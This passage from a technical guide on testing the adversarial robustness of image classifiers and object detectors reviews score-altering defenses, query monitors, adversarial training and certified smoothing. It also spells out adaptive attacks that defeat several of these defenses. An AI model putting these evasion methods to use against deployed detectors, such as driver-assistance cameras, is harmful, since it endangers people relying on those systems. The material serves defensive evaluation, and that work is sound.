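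Testers can compare two attacks more precisely by running both on the same images. Suppose attack A succeeds on 28 of 100 images and attack B on 18. If each attack had its own 100 images, the margin of error on the 10-point difference would be about 11.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. If both attacks ran on the same 100 images, the tester can count the images on which only one succeeded. If only A succeeded on 15 images and only B on 5, the margin of error is about 8.5 points, and chance is a less likely explanation.

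The margin of error depends more on the number of images than on the number of objects. One hundred photographs with seven objects each aren't equivalent to 700 separate tests, because objects in the same photograph share lighting, background and perturbation. There is no simple formula for the margin of error of mAP, but the tester can estimate it with a bootstrap, which involves drawing 100 images at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recomputing mAP. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval.

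Running more seeds on each image shows how much the search depends on luck, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having few images. With a fixed number of queries, running three seeds each on more images is usually better than running ten seeds each on a small set.

A margin of error doesn't account for bias in how the images were chosen. The 27.7%, for example, comes from images with exactly one detection, so even a narrow margin around it wouldn't apply to scenes with several objects. Liang and colleagues used the first 100 images in the COCO validation set's loading order. A random sample of the images the detector will process in use would be better.

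Testers can postpone many of these decisions by logging every returned list of boxes with its image, seed and query number, and saving each final adversarial image. They can then change the IoU threshold or the definition of success later without repeating the queries. The new results will still depend on the attack's original objective and stopping rule. For example, an attack that stopped as soon as an IoU fell below 0.5 may look weak under a threshold of 0.3 only because it stopped early.

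## Testing defenses that alter scores or monitor queries

A score-based attack needs informative scores and many similar queries, and a defender can interfere with either without retraining the model. Some defenses change the scores before the attacker sees them, and others monitor incoming images for signs of an attack. Both kinds of defense can make Square Attack or NES fail even though adversarial images still exist, so a test should include attackers who know about the defense. Almost all published tests used image classifiers, and some of the results don't apply to detectors.

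### Rounding or withholding scores

The simplest defense is to return scores with fewer digits. With two decimals, a score change of 0.002 alters the reported score only about one time in five, as does a change of 0.02 with one decimal. This hurts NES most. Square Attack makes much larger changes to the image, and a square that lowers the score by 0.03 still changes a score reported to two decimals.

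Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) write in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* that a defender can easily stop score-based attacks by truncating the scores or adding noise to them, but they don't test this. The claim seems too optimistic for object detectors, because an attacker can also use the box coordinates. As a box slides off a pedestrian, its IoU with the original box falls, and the attacker can use that IoU as a loss.

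Withholding the scores completely does not prevent decision-based attacks such as the Evaporate Attack. It also stops ordinary customers from setting their own confidence threshold.

### Random noise

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) adds new random noise to every image x before the model processes it. The model receives x + νv, where each entry of v comes from a standard normal distribution and ν sets the size of the noise. ν is commonly 0.01 or 0.02, which is about 2.5 or 5 brightness steps out of 255. Larger values would change too many of the model's answers on ordinary images.

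The same image now gets a slightly different score each time. Suppose a step truly lowers the loss by 0.01, and each reading of the loss has noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The attacker compares one reading before the step with one after it, so the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2, or about 0.028. The step appears to raise the loss if this noise adds more than 0.01 to the difference, which happens 36% of the time when the noise is normally distributed.

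Averaging 16 readings of each image divides the noise by four. The good step then looks harmful only about 8% of the time, but the attack needs 16 times as many queries. A 4,000-query attack that cost $8 at the earlier illustrative price would need 64,000 queries and cost $128. On a purchased camera that processes 100 images a second, it would take 11 minutes instead of 40 seconds. Noise makes the attack slower or more expensive, but the detector is still vulnerable. The effect is greatest for small steps, since a step of 0.001 needs 100 times as many readings as a step of 0.01 for the same error rate.

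Random search can also get stuck if it stores the lowest loss measured so far and never measures it again. After 50 changes that make no real difference, the lowest of the 50 readings will typically be about 0.045 below the true loss. A step that lowers the true loss by 0.01 then has only about a 4% chance of beating the stored value. Querying the current image again before each comparison solves this and only doubles the number of queries. Without this change, a tester running Square Attack may conclude that a model is robust when the search is just stuck.

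In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) tested small input noise against eight attacks on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet image datasets. They concluded that the noise can "neutralize most query-based attacks" with almost no loss of accuracy. Later tests with larger query budgets were less favorable.

### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) randomize the output instead. A classifier computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. *Random Logit Scaling* (RLS) multiplies all the logits by one random number m, redrawn for every query. This raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power m, so the classes stay in the same order and accuracy doesn't change.

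Suppose a classifier gives a photograph 0.80 for "cat", 0.15 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox". The true margin is 0.65, but the reported margin is 0.34 with m = 0.5 and 0.99 with m = 3. Most attack steps change the margin by much less than that.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested RLS on three CIFAR-10 classifiers and on ResNet-50 with ImageNet images. The table shows the attack success rates on ResNet-50, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries:

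| Defense | Accuracy lost (points) | NES | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 0.9 | 97.0% | 85.9% | 64.5% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 2.1 | 83.8% | 75.5% | 52.2% |
| RLS, m from 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 59.6% | 24.5% |
| RLS, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 56.9% | 48.5% | 21.4% |

The weaker setting of input noise hardly affected NES, probably because NES already combines many queries in each step (60 in this experiment). NES is usually weaker than Square Attack, but a defense can reverse this, so a tester should run both. On a ResNet-18 CIFAR-10 classifier, RLS with m up to 10 held Square Attack to 59.9% but NES only to 79.4%.

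With m up to 1,000, the successful Square Attacks on ResNet-50 averaged 14 queries, compared with 74 on the undefended model. Most of these attacks probably succeeded with the starting stripes or the first few squares. After that, one misleadingly low reading could block the search.

The size of the effect is uncertain. For Square Attack on ResNet-18 with m up to 10, Dashtbani and colleagues report a success rate of 59.9% on 1,000 images but 69.3% on all 10,000 test images. Sampling error should account for only about three points of that 9.4-point gap.

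Another test let the attacker average several readings per step. On ResNet-18, Square Attack's success rate rose from 40.5% to 55.5% against RLS, and from 56.8% to 82.7% against input noise of 0.01, when the attacker averaged ten readings. But the attack with averaging could use 10,000 queries, and the attack without it only 1,000, so the gain may have come from the extra queries instead of the averaging. In the main experiment, which used a different image sample, Square Attack with 10,000 queries and no averaging reached 59.9% against RLS and 89.8% against the input noise.

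It may also be better to attack RLS without averaging. RLS multiplies every logit by the same m, so m cancels out of a ratio such as the gap between the first and second logits divided by the gap between the first and third. An attack that minimized this ratio would have no noise to average out, as long as the service returned enough classes and digits to compute it. A thorough test of RLS should include such an attack.

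### Reshaping the scores

A defense can also mislead the attacker without randomness. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) introduced this approach in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (AAA). It divides the margin between the top two logits into intervals and, in the simplest version, AAA-linear, reverses the direction within each one. If c is the middle of the interval, the attacker sees:

reported margin = c − (true margin − c)

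*Dashed Line Defense* (DLD) also uses intervals, but switches back and forth between two lines within each. On the upper line the reported margin falls as the true margin falls, and on the lower line it rises. With intervals 6 wide, as in the experiments, the two defenses would report:

| True margin | AAA-linear | DLD |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 11.5 | 8.15 |
| 4.9 | 1.1 | 5.23 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
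| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.90 |
| 2.1 | 3.9 | 1.17 |

Under AAA-linear, an attacker who has brought the true margin down to 4.9 sees a margin of 1.1. Lowering the true margin further within the interval raises the reported margin, so an ordinary search rejects the step. The search would accept only a single step that takes the true margin below 0, at which point the attack has already succeeded.

Chen and colleagues tested AAA on eight classifiers with six attacks. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack, a CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 80.6% with AAA-linear and 0.1% with no defense. AAA also adjusts the reported confidence to match how often the classifier is right, which made the scores slightly more reliable for ordinary users.

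An attacker who knows about AAA-linear can look for a higher reported margin instead of a lower one. When Chen and colleagues tried this with 100 queries, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 57.3%. They proposed a smoother version, AAA-sine, whose curve alternates between rising and falling. It kept 76.4% accuracy in the same test, which they took as evidence that it could withstand adaptive attacks.

But 100 queries were too few to test the defense. Dashtbani and colleagues later attacked AAA-sine with a search that changes direction after ten steps without progress. The search succeeded 81.4% of the time on ResNet-18, compared with 45.8% for plain Square Attack, and its successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average.

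*Dashed Line Defense* tests a similar attack, as well as one based on simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse reading in order to escape a trap. The experiments used three ImageNet classifiers, 2,500 queries and an L∞ budget of 0.05. The table shows the accuracy that remained on one of them, WideResNet-50, counting only images it originally classified correctly:

| Defense | Plain Square Attack | Changing direction | Simulated annealing |
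|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 58.1% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 53.3% | 55.7% | 56.2% |
| AAA-sine | 52.4% | 36.8% | 55.9% |
| AAA-linear | 73.4% | 22.2% | 61.9% |
| DLD | 72.3% | 71.9% | 60.9% |

Searching for higher readings instead of lower ones defeats AAA-linear but not DLD. Suppose the attacker stuck at a true margin of 4.0 in the earlier DLD example tried this. The image with a reading of 3.90 would be real progress, but the attacker would prefer the one with a reading of 5.23, which is actually worse.

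The paper takes the lowest accuracy in the DLD row, 60.9%, as its worst case. That isn't strong evidence of robustness, because simulated annealing left 58.1% accuracy even with no defense. The attack was already poor, and DLD made it only slightly worse. The other two classifiers show the same pattern. Before using an adaptive attack to judge a defense, the tester should check that the attack still works well on the undefended model.

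All the attacks in that comparison were versions of Square Attack, chosen for its strength on undefended models. The RLS results suggest that NES should be included too.

A randomized version of DLD also has a mathematical guarantee that holds even against unlimited queries. If no step changes the margin by more than 0.5, an ordinary search starting from a margin of at least 6 has at most a 1 in 2,048 chance of succeeding. If steps can change the margin by 3, the limit rises to 1 in 2. The guarantee is therefore weak for attacks that take large steps, and it doesn't cover searches that accept worse readings.

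### Gradient confusion

AAA and DLD use the same curve for every image. The defense in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026) instead calculates how the model's logits respond to each input value. It then chooses probabilities that make the attacker's apparent gradient point as far as possible from the true one, without changing the top class. The defense makes the classifier about 15% slower.

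The tests covered ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and both ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, with 1,000 queries per image. Square Attack's success rate under an L∞ limit fell from 99.4% to 30.7% on ResNet-18, and from 97.9% to 33.8% on ViT-B/16. AAA-sine lowered the rate further on ViT-B/16, to 26.7%.

The defense changes the scores considerably. The paper limits the total change in the probabilities to 0.5 but reports an average of 0.58 on ImageNet, perhaps because a later step rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A total change of 0.58 could lower a top score from 0.92 to 0.63.

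During attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, the angle between the apparent direction and the true one averaged about 25 to 28 degrees. A small step that is 28 degrees off still makes 88% of the progress of a step in the true direction, so the change in direction doesn't seem large enough to explain the whole fall in success rate. Jumps in the returned scores may matter more.

The adaptive test was weak because it used averaging and changing direction, neither of which was designed for this defense. The defense always gives the same image the same scores, so averaging ten readings uses nine extra queries without improving the estimate. On ViT-B/16, averaging succeeded on 24.0% of images and changing direction on 30.1%, while plain Square Attack succeeded on 33.8%. The paper gives 30.1% as the worst case, but it should be at least 33.8%.

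### What these defenses do to a detector

Chen and colleagues suggest using AAA in autonomous driving, but they didn't test it on a detector. None of these score defenses seems to have a published test on object detectors, so testers have to measure the effects themselves, starting with accuracy on clean images.

Keeping the top class is enough to preserve a classifier's accuracy, but a detector also compares scores with a threshold and with the scores of other boxes. Many YOLO detectors compute each class score s separately. Multiplying the logit by m then raises the odds, s / (1 − s), to the power m. For three objects in a street scene, this gives:

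| Object | True score | Score with m = 0.5 | Score with m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.92 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Distant cyclist | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Lamp post that looks like a person | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detector would report the lamp post as a person when m = 0.5 and miss the cyclist when m = 5, even without an attack. If m is random between 0.5 and 10, the detector misses the cyclist whenever m exceeds about 2.7, which happens in 77% of images.

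Rescaling can also change which box survives NMS. Some detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, give each box a set of class probabilities that add up to 1. Imagine two overlapping boxes on the same pedestrian:

- Box 1 has 0.60 for "person", 0.39 for one other class and 0.01 for a third.
- Box 2 has 0.55 for "person" and 0.05 for each of nine other classes.

NMS would normally keep box 1. With m = 2, the "person" scores become 0.70 and 0.93, so NMS keeps box 2 and may delete box 1. Both boxes still have "person" as their top class, but the detector may return a box that fits less well.

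A defender can avoid these problems by changing the scores only after thresholding and NMS, so the list of boxes stays the same. But mAP may still fall, because it depends on how detections from all the test images rank together. Suppose a correct box in one image has a score of 0.80 and a false box in another has 0.70. If m is 0.5 for the first image and 3 for the second, the scores become 0.67 and 0.93, and the false box moves ahead. The attacker still sees a box disappear when its true score falls below the threshold.

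Input noise affects the detector before any of these steps. If an object's score averages 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.02, it falls below a threshold of 0.25 in about 16% of queries. On video, the object's detection would flicker. Small and distant objects are the most likely to have scores this close to the threshold.

AAA and gradient confusion could also be too slow for a detector. They solve a small optimization problem for each set of class probabilities, and a detector outputs a set for every box, whereas a classifier outputs only one per image. The tester should time the whole system on crowded images.

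For these reasons, it makes sense to run the clean test set several times with the defense on. The results should include mAP and the share of objects missed at the threshold the system will use.

### Monitors that compare queries

A query monitor stores past queries and raises an alarm if the similarity between a new image and its closest stored match exceeds a threshold (*AdvQDet*, 2024). Blacklight, an earlier monitor, speeds up the comparison by storing short codes, called hashes, for small sections of each image. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links similar queries into a graph and looks at the pattern of the whole group.

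Some of these monitors are claimed to stop every adaptive attack. Ali, Azad and colleagues independently tested three such monitors in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and found substantial weaknesses in all of them.

False alarms are a serious problem where ordinary images look alike. Ali and colleagues measured how often AdvQDet matched images of German traffic signs to signs of a different class. At a similarity threshold of 0.90, it raised a false alarm for 99.5% of 80 km/h sign images and 16.4% of stop sign images. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced these rates to 72.6% and 0.5%. After an alarm, AdvQDet returns its stored answer for the most similar earlier image, so a driver-assistance system could get the wrong speed limit.

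Video makes false alarms a bigger problem, because a camera that sends 30 frames a second to a detector produces 1,800 images a minute, most of them almost identical to the one before. *Query Provenance Analysis* includes a false-alarm test on frames from 100 videos. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, most of Blacklight's false alarms came from camera stills.

Lee and colleagues published a monitor in June 2026 that also uses the history of the scores. Its first stage groups similar queries. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the second stage tracks the score of the class that the model predicted for the group's first image. It then uses the Ljung–Box statistical test to check whether later scores depend on earlier ones. They should during an attack, because the attacker uses each response to choose the next query.

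They tested it on the first 50 queries of five attacks, three decision-based and two score-based, mixed with ordinary images and camera stills. These are the averages on ImageNet:

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 6% |

The new monitor detected ImageNet attacks after an average of 45 queries, which is early enough to interrupt most of the searches described so far. But even a 6% false-alarm rate could be too high. The paper defines this rate once as a share of ordinary queries and once as a share of flagged ones. If the first definition is right, a service with a million ordinary queries a day would get 60,000 false alarms.

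The monitor also relies on the assumption that scores from ordinary video don't depend on earlier ones, which seems doubtful for a detector. As a pedestrian walks toward a camera, the score may rise steadily from 0.50 to 0.90 over several seconds, which is the kind of trend the monitor is designed to detect. In the experiment above, the team shuffled the camera stills, which would remove any such trend. They found no false alarms in a separate test with successive stills, but that test included only 300 ordinary sequences of 50 images, across three kinds, so the result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1% per sequence.

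A detector monitor also needs a rule for which score to follow. It has to match boxes between frames, and it may lose track of an object when two people cross. Testers should use unedited video in its original order, including people approaching, cars passing and lights changing. They should report false alarms per hour for each camera, since the operator will have to deal with those alarms.

### Testing beyond score-based attacks

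A defense that changes only the scores doesn't move the decision boundary. The papers on AAA, RLS and DLD all acknowledge that their defenses don't protect against decision-based attacks. Transfer attacks don't use the target's scores, so they still work. A white-box attacker can leave out the step that changes the scores. Input noise is a partial exception, since it can change the answer for images close to the boundary.

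Query monitors can detect decision-based attacks, and Lee and colleagues' monitor detected nearly all the queries from three such attacks. But a transfer attack may send only one image, so a monitor has no earlier queries to compare it with. EBAD, the surrogate-based attack on detectors, was limited to five queries in its main test, fewer than the 15 that the second stage of Lee and colleagues' monitor requires. An attacker who has bought the camera and extracted its weights doesn't need to query it at all.

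The score-based part of the test should include attacks designed for the particular defense:

| Defense | Adaptive test |
|---|---|
| Rounding | Use larger steps, and use changes in the boxes as well as the scores |
| Input noise | Measure the current image again, and try several amounts of averaging at the same total number of queries |
| RLS | Use a loss in which m cancels out, if the service returns enough class scores |
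| AAA | Change direction when progress stops |
| DLD | Tune a search that accepts some worse readings, and check it on the undefended model |
| Gradient confusion | Design an attack for this defense, and report the plain attack too if it does better |

A tester with access to the undefended model can also check directly whether the model is still vulnerable. They run Square Attack with the defense off, save the adversarial images and send each one once to the defended version. If the defense never changes a classifier's top class, every saved image will still succeed. On WideResNet-50, plain Square Attack reduced accuracy to 1.6% without a defense but only to 72.3% with DLD. Sending the saved images to the DLD version would lower its accuracy to 1.6%.

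On a detector, this replay also shows whether the defense has changed the results of thresholding or NMS. If the pedestrian is missing from the undefended detector's output but present in the defended detector's output, the tester should repeat the query several times. If the pedestrian appears in only some of the outputs, random scaling or noise may be the cause, and a car that processes each frame once could still miss them.

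## Testing detectors built to be robust

A defense can also change the detector itself, so that small changes to the image no longer produce wrong boxes. If this works, it protects against every kind of attacker, including those that score-altering defenses and query monitors don't stop. But this robustness is hard to verify, because a retrained detector may resist the attacks used in its training and still fail against slightly different ones.

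### Adversarial training with two losses

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the detector during training and teaches it the right answers for the attacked images. The loss here is the training loss, which rises as the answers get worse, so the attack tries to raise it and the training tries to lower it:

minimize over the weights θ: the average over images of max L(x + δ, θ), with every value of δ between −ε and ε

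The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box method. It moves every image value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result to the perturbation budget and repeats.

A detector's training loss has a classification part, for wrong labels, and a localization part, for badly placed boxes. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) found that the gradients of the two parts only partly agree. Suppose one pixel value has a classification gradient of 0.3 and a localization gradient of −0.2. The sum is 0.1, so an attack on the total loss raises that value, which makes the box slightly more accurate.

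Their method, known as MTD, keeps the two attacks separate:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Take one full-sized step that raises the classification loss.
3. From the same starting point, take one full-sized step that raises the localization loss.
4. Compute the total loss on both images and keep the worse image.
5. Update the weights using that image.

If the first image has a total loss of 4.1 and the second has 3.2, the detector trains on the first.

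Zhang and Wang tested this on the SSD detector with PASCAL VOC images and an L∞ budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255. DAG and RAP are white-box attacks that other researchers had designed. The table shows mAP in percent:

| Attack used in training | Clean images | Classification attack | Localization attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Classification only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
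| Localization only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Total loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Worse of the two (MTD) | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

MTD gave the best results against three of the four attacks, but it lowered the detector's accuracy on clean COCO images from 39.8 to 27.8 mAP.

Later methods changed how the training attack treats the different losses. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) balances the attack across classes, so that common ones such as "person" don't dominate it, and caps each part of the loss. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) also trains on the worse of the two images, but normalizes clean and adversarial images separately inside the network. According to the survey *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (Thunuguntla, Tadepalli and Raffa, 2025), this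 raised clean mAP by 1.1 points, but the detector resisted only weak attacks.

### Starting from a robust backbone

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, retested several of these defenses with a stronger white-box attack. Earlier tests had used PGD steps as large as the whole perturbation budget. Li and colleagues tried four step sizes and chose the most damaging, a quarter of the budget, for their 20-step attack. Under their classification attack, an SSD detector trained with MTD kept an mAP of 19.6%, while one trained on attacks against the total loss kept 20.7%, so MTD no longer had an advantage.

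Changing the backbone helped much more. Developers usually train the backbone to classify ImageNet pictures, then train the whole detector on a smaller set of images with boxes. The earlier defenses used adversarial images only in the second stage. Li and colleagues started with a publicly available backbone that had already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet, and continued adversarial training on the whole detector. These are their results for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, with a budget of 8/255:

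| Backbone before detector training | Learning rate for the backbone | Clean mAP | mAP under the classification attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with no adversarial training at all | Normal | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | Normal | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust | Normal | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust | Zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Robust | One-tenth of normal | 69.7 | 32.2 |

The last four rows use the same optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. With that optimizer, the normal learning rate destroyed almost all the benefit of the robust backbone. A developer's statement that a detector "uses a robust backbone" therefore doesn't show that the detector is robust, and the tester should attack the finished detector.

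The backbone mattered more than the rest of the detector. On COCO with a budget of 4/255, Faster R-CNN, FCOS and the transformer-based DN-DETR kept 32.4%, 31.7% and 32.0% mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 when all three used the same robust ConvNeXt-T backbone. Faster R-CNN with a robust ResNet-50 kept only 25.5%. Adversarial images also transferred better between detectors that shared a backbone than between those that shared the other parts. A good surrogate for a robust detector therefore has the same robust backbone.

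Small objects remained easy to attack. Averaged over the ten COCO thresholds, the three ConvNeXt-T detectors kept 29% to 33% on large objects but only 7% to 9% on small ones. The overall figure therefore overstates robustness for small objects such as distant pedestrians.

### RobustDet and attacks with small steps

RobustDet, from *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), tries to preserve accuracy on clean images. A small added network, called a discriminator, estimates whether an image is adversarial, and the detector applies different filters to clean and adversarial images. In the tests by Li and colleagues, RobustDet's clean mAP was 75.4%, close to the 76.2% of an ordinary SSD. The 2022 paper had reported 41.5% under a classification attack with a budget of 8/255.

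Li and colleagues attacked RobustDet using its published code and weights. They kept the budget at 8 and changed only the step size, from 8 to 2. RobustDet's mAP fell to 0.7%, lower than the undefended SSD's 1.3%.

They found that the discriminator worked only on large perturbations. In an attack that starts from the clean image and takes steps of 8, the first step moves almost every pixel value by the full 8. After that, each value can differ from the original only by −8, 0 or 8. With steps of 2, values can also differ by 2, 4 or 6, and the attack can build up a perturbation that the discriminator doesn't recognize. Thunuguntla and colleagues describe a later study in which RobustDet also did badly when the attack took only two or three steps. That study introduced a detector that sorts images into clean, weakly attacked and strongly attacked.

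This matters for score-based tests because Square Attack, SignHunter and PRFA set nearly every value to its limit. The discriminator might recognize their images for the same reason it recognized attacks with steps of 8, in which case RobustDet would pass a test that used only those three. Repeating each attack with smaller budgets, such as 2/255 and 4/255, is a simple precaution. Any image within the smaller budget is also within the larger one, so if a detector does worse at 2/255 than at 8/255, the attack at 8/255 missed more damaging images within its budget.

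### Which attacks to train on

Winter and colleagues compared sets of training images by fine-tuning COCO-trained versions of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on adversarial versions of the VOC2007 training images, made with the four attacks in their benchmark. EBAD and CAA mainly change labels, OSFD causes errors of any kind, and PhantomSponges adds false objects. The table shows mAP in percent, with each attack's ε in parentheses. The OSFD test images came from an attack on the same type of detector.

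| Fine-tuned on | YOLOv3, clean | YOLOv3, EBAD (50) | YOLOv3, OSFD | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, EBAD (50) | Faster R-CNN, OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 79.3 | 24.9 | 3.4 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 80.4 | 30.2 | 3.6 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 78.1 | 33.9 | 7.9 |
| CAA (30) | 72.2 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 76.9 | 59.0 | 38.0 |
| EBAD (50) | 68.7 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 74.9 | 64.5 | 33.7 |
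| OSFD | 73.5 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 74.5 | 51.5 | 67.4 |
| 50% OSFD, 50% EBAD (50) | 71.9 | 65.2 | 67.2 | 73.5 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD (50) | 73.0 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 62.1 | 65.8 |

Training on one attack did not protect equally well against the others. Faster R-CNN trained on EBAD had 64.5% mAP under EBAD but only 33.7% under OSFD. Training on a mixture of 75% OSFD and 25% EBAD came within about two points of the better single-attack result in every case. Compared with fine-tuning on clean images, this mixture lowered clean mAP by 2.8 points on YOLOv3 and 6.1 on Faster R-CNN. Using CAA instead of EBAD in the mixture helped less, and YOLOv3 had 58.4% mAP under EBAD.

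Winter and colleagues conclude that a fully adversarial training set is better than one that includes clean images. Their results support this more strongly for YOLOv3 than for Faster R-CNN. When they cut the share of OSFD images from 100% to 25%, YOLOv3 gained 0.6 points on clean images and lost 5.0 under OSFD. Faster R-CNN gained 3.3 points on clean images and lost 9.4 under OSFD, but it also gained 4.2 under EBAD. For Faster R-CNN, the best training mix depends on how often the system will face attacks, and which ones.

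A bigger problem with these results is that Winter and colleagues seem to have tested each newly trained detector on the old attack images instead of remaking the attacks for it. They don't report remaking them, and YOLOv3 trained on EBAD (50) scored 68.7% on clean images but 70.0% on images attacked with EBAD at ε = 10. An attack aimed at that detector should not have made it more accurate.

If the old images were reused, they were white-box attacks on the original weights but only transfer attacks on the new weights. This could also explain why fine-tuning YOLOv3 on clean images raised its mAP under EBAD at ε = 10 from 22.0% to 48.7%. Winter and colleagues attribute that gain to a closer match between the training and test data.

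Li and colleagues' best Faster R-CNN detectors kept about 32% under a classification attack aimed at them with a budget of 8/255. The detector trained on the mixture above kept 62% under EBAD with a budget of 50/255. The attacks differ, but fine-tuning on a fixed set of images is unlikely to have produced a detector that much more robust. The benchmark is good evidence about which training mixtures resist existing adversarial images, but weak evidence about whether they resist attackers who adapt.

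### A guarantee from median smoothing

All the results so far depend on which attacks researchers tried. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead offers a certified defense, with a mathematical guarantee that covers perturbations up to a chosen L2 norm. It works with an existing detector without retraining.

The method makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and runs the detector on all of them. It then takes the median of each box coordinate. The median works better than the mean here because a few very inaccurate boxes can shift the mean far but hardly affect the median.

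Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and ε the attacker's L2 budget. For any perturbation δ with a norm of at most ε:

q(Φ(−ε/σ)) ≤ median at x + δ ≤ q(Φ(ε/σ))

Here q(p) is the p-quantile of the outputs on noisy copies of the clean image, meaning that a fraction p of them fall below it, and Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below z. If ε/σ is 1, the median under attack stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of these outputs, because Φ(−1) is about 0.16 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. If ε/σ is 2, it stays between the 2nd and 98th percentiles.

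Suppose the 84th percentile for the pedestrian's left edge is 109 pixels, meaning the detector puts the edge at 109 or less for 84% of the noisy copies. A perturbation with ε/σ = 1 moves the center of the cloud of copies by one standard deviation. In the worst case, the copies with an edge at 109 or less lie on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves the cloud straight toward the other side, which lowers their share from 84% to 50%. At least half the copies still give 109 or less, so the median can't exceed 109.

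The bounds on the coordinates also limit how far an attack can lower the IoU. Suppose the clean box runs from 100 to 200 pixels horizontally, and its top and bottom stay fixed. If the left edge can move between 92 and 109 and the right edge between 190 and 208, the worst case is a box from 109 to 190. Its IoU with the clean box is 0.81, so no attack within the radius can push the IoU below 0.5.

This argument holds however the attacker found the perturbation, whether by using the model's weights, by reading its scores or by guessing. If a score-based attack within the radius breaks the bound, the likely causes are a programming error or too few noisy copies to estimate the percentiles.

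The guarantee has practical limits. The number of boxes varies between copies, so Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes and group them into bins to compare matching boxes across copies. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 16% of the clean copies, an attacker with ε/σ = 1 might raise that to 50%.

The certified radius is also small. With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1 gives an L2 radius of 0.25. Changing every value of a 640 by 480 color image by 0.05, as PRFA may do, gives an L2 norm of 48, 192 times as large. Certifying a radius of 48 at the same ratio would require σ = 48, which would add enough noise to hide the image.

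The method is also slow. According to Thunuguntla and colleagues, it used 2,000 noisy copies per image. At 100 images a second, each answer would take 20 seconds, and a 4,000-query attack on one image would take over 22 hours. Checking the guarantee itself makes more sense than spending the whole test budget on attacking it.

### What researchers tested these defenses against

Score-based attacks are almost absent from the published tests. Thunuguntla and colleagues list 21 defenses for detectors that lack a formal guarantee, and record which of nine kinds of attack each defense's inventors tested it against. All nine kinds rely on gradients, from either the target or a surrogate, so by this count none of the defenses faced score-based queries. Nine of the 21 faced only one of the nine kinds.

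The survey's list may omit tests that don't fit its columns. For example, one ensemble defense was also tested against patch attacks, which the survey leaves out. But the evaluation procedure that Thunuguntla and colleagues recommend also lacks query-based attacks, though it includes white-box and transfer attacks. On the attack side, the 2022 review found that more than half of recent black-box attacks had not been tested against any mitigation.

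### Gradient masking

Tests that use only gradients can't rule out gradient masking, in which a defense makes the gradients useless but small changes to the image can still cause wrong answers. Suppose a defense rounds each image value to the nearest tenth before passing it to the detector. Raising a value from 0.52 to 0.521 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Square Attack with a budget of 0.05 might raise the same value to 0.57, which rounds to 0.6 instead of 0.5. It would push about half of all values to a different tenth, and the detector might then miss a pedestrian. A white-box attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, and PGD will usually work again.

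Training can also cause masking. Thunuguntla and colleagues note that models trained on weak single-step attacks typically fail against attacks with many steps. MTD's training attack takes a single step, so Zhang and Wang checked for this by increasing the number of steps in the test. The accuracy of their single-loss versions stayed fairly stable, which is a good sign. However, the later retests still found lower robustness than the original tests had.

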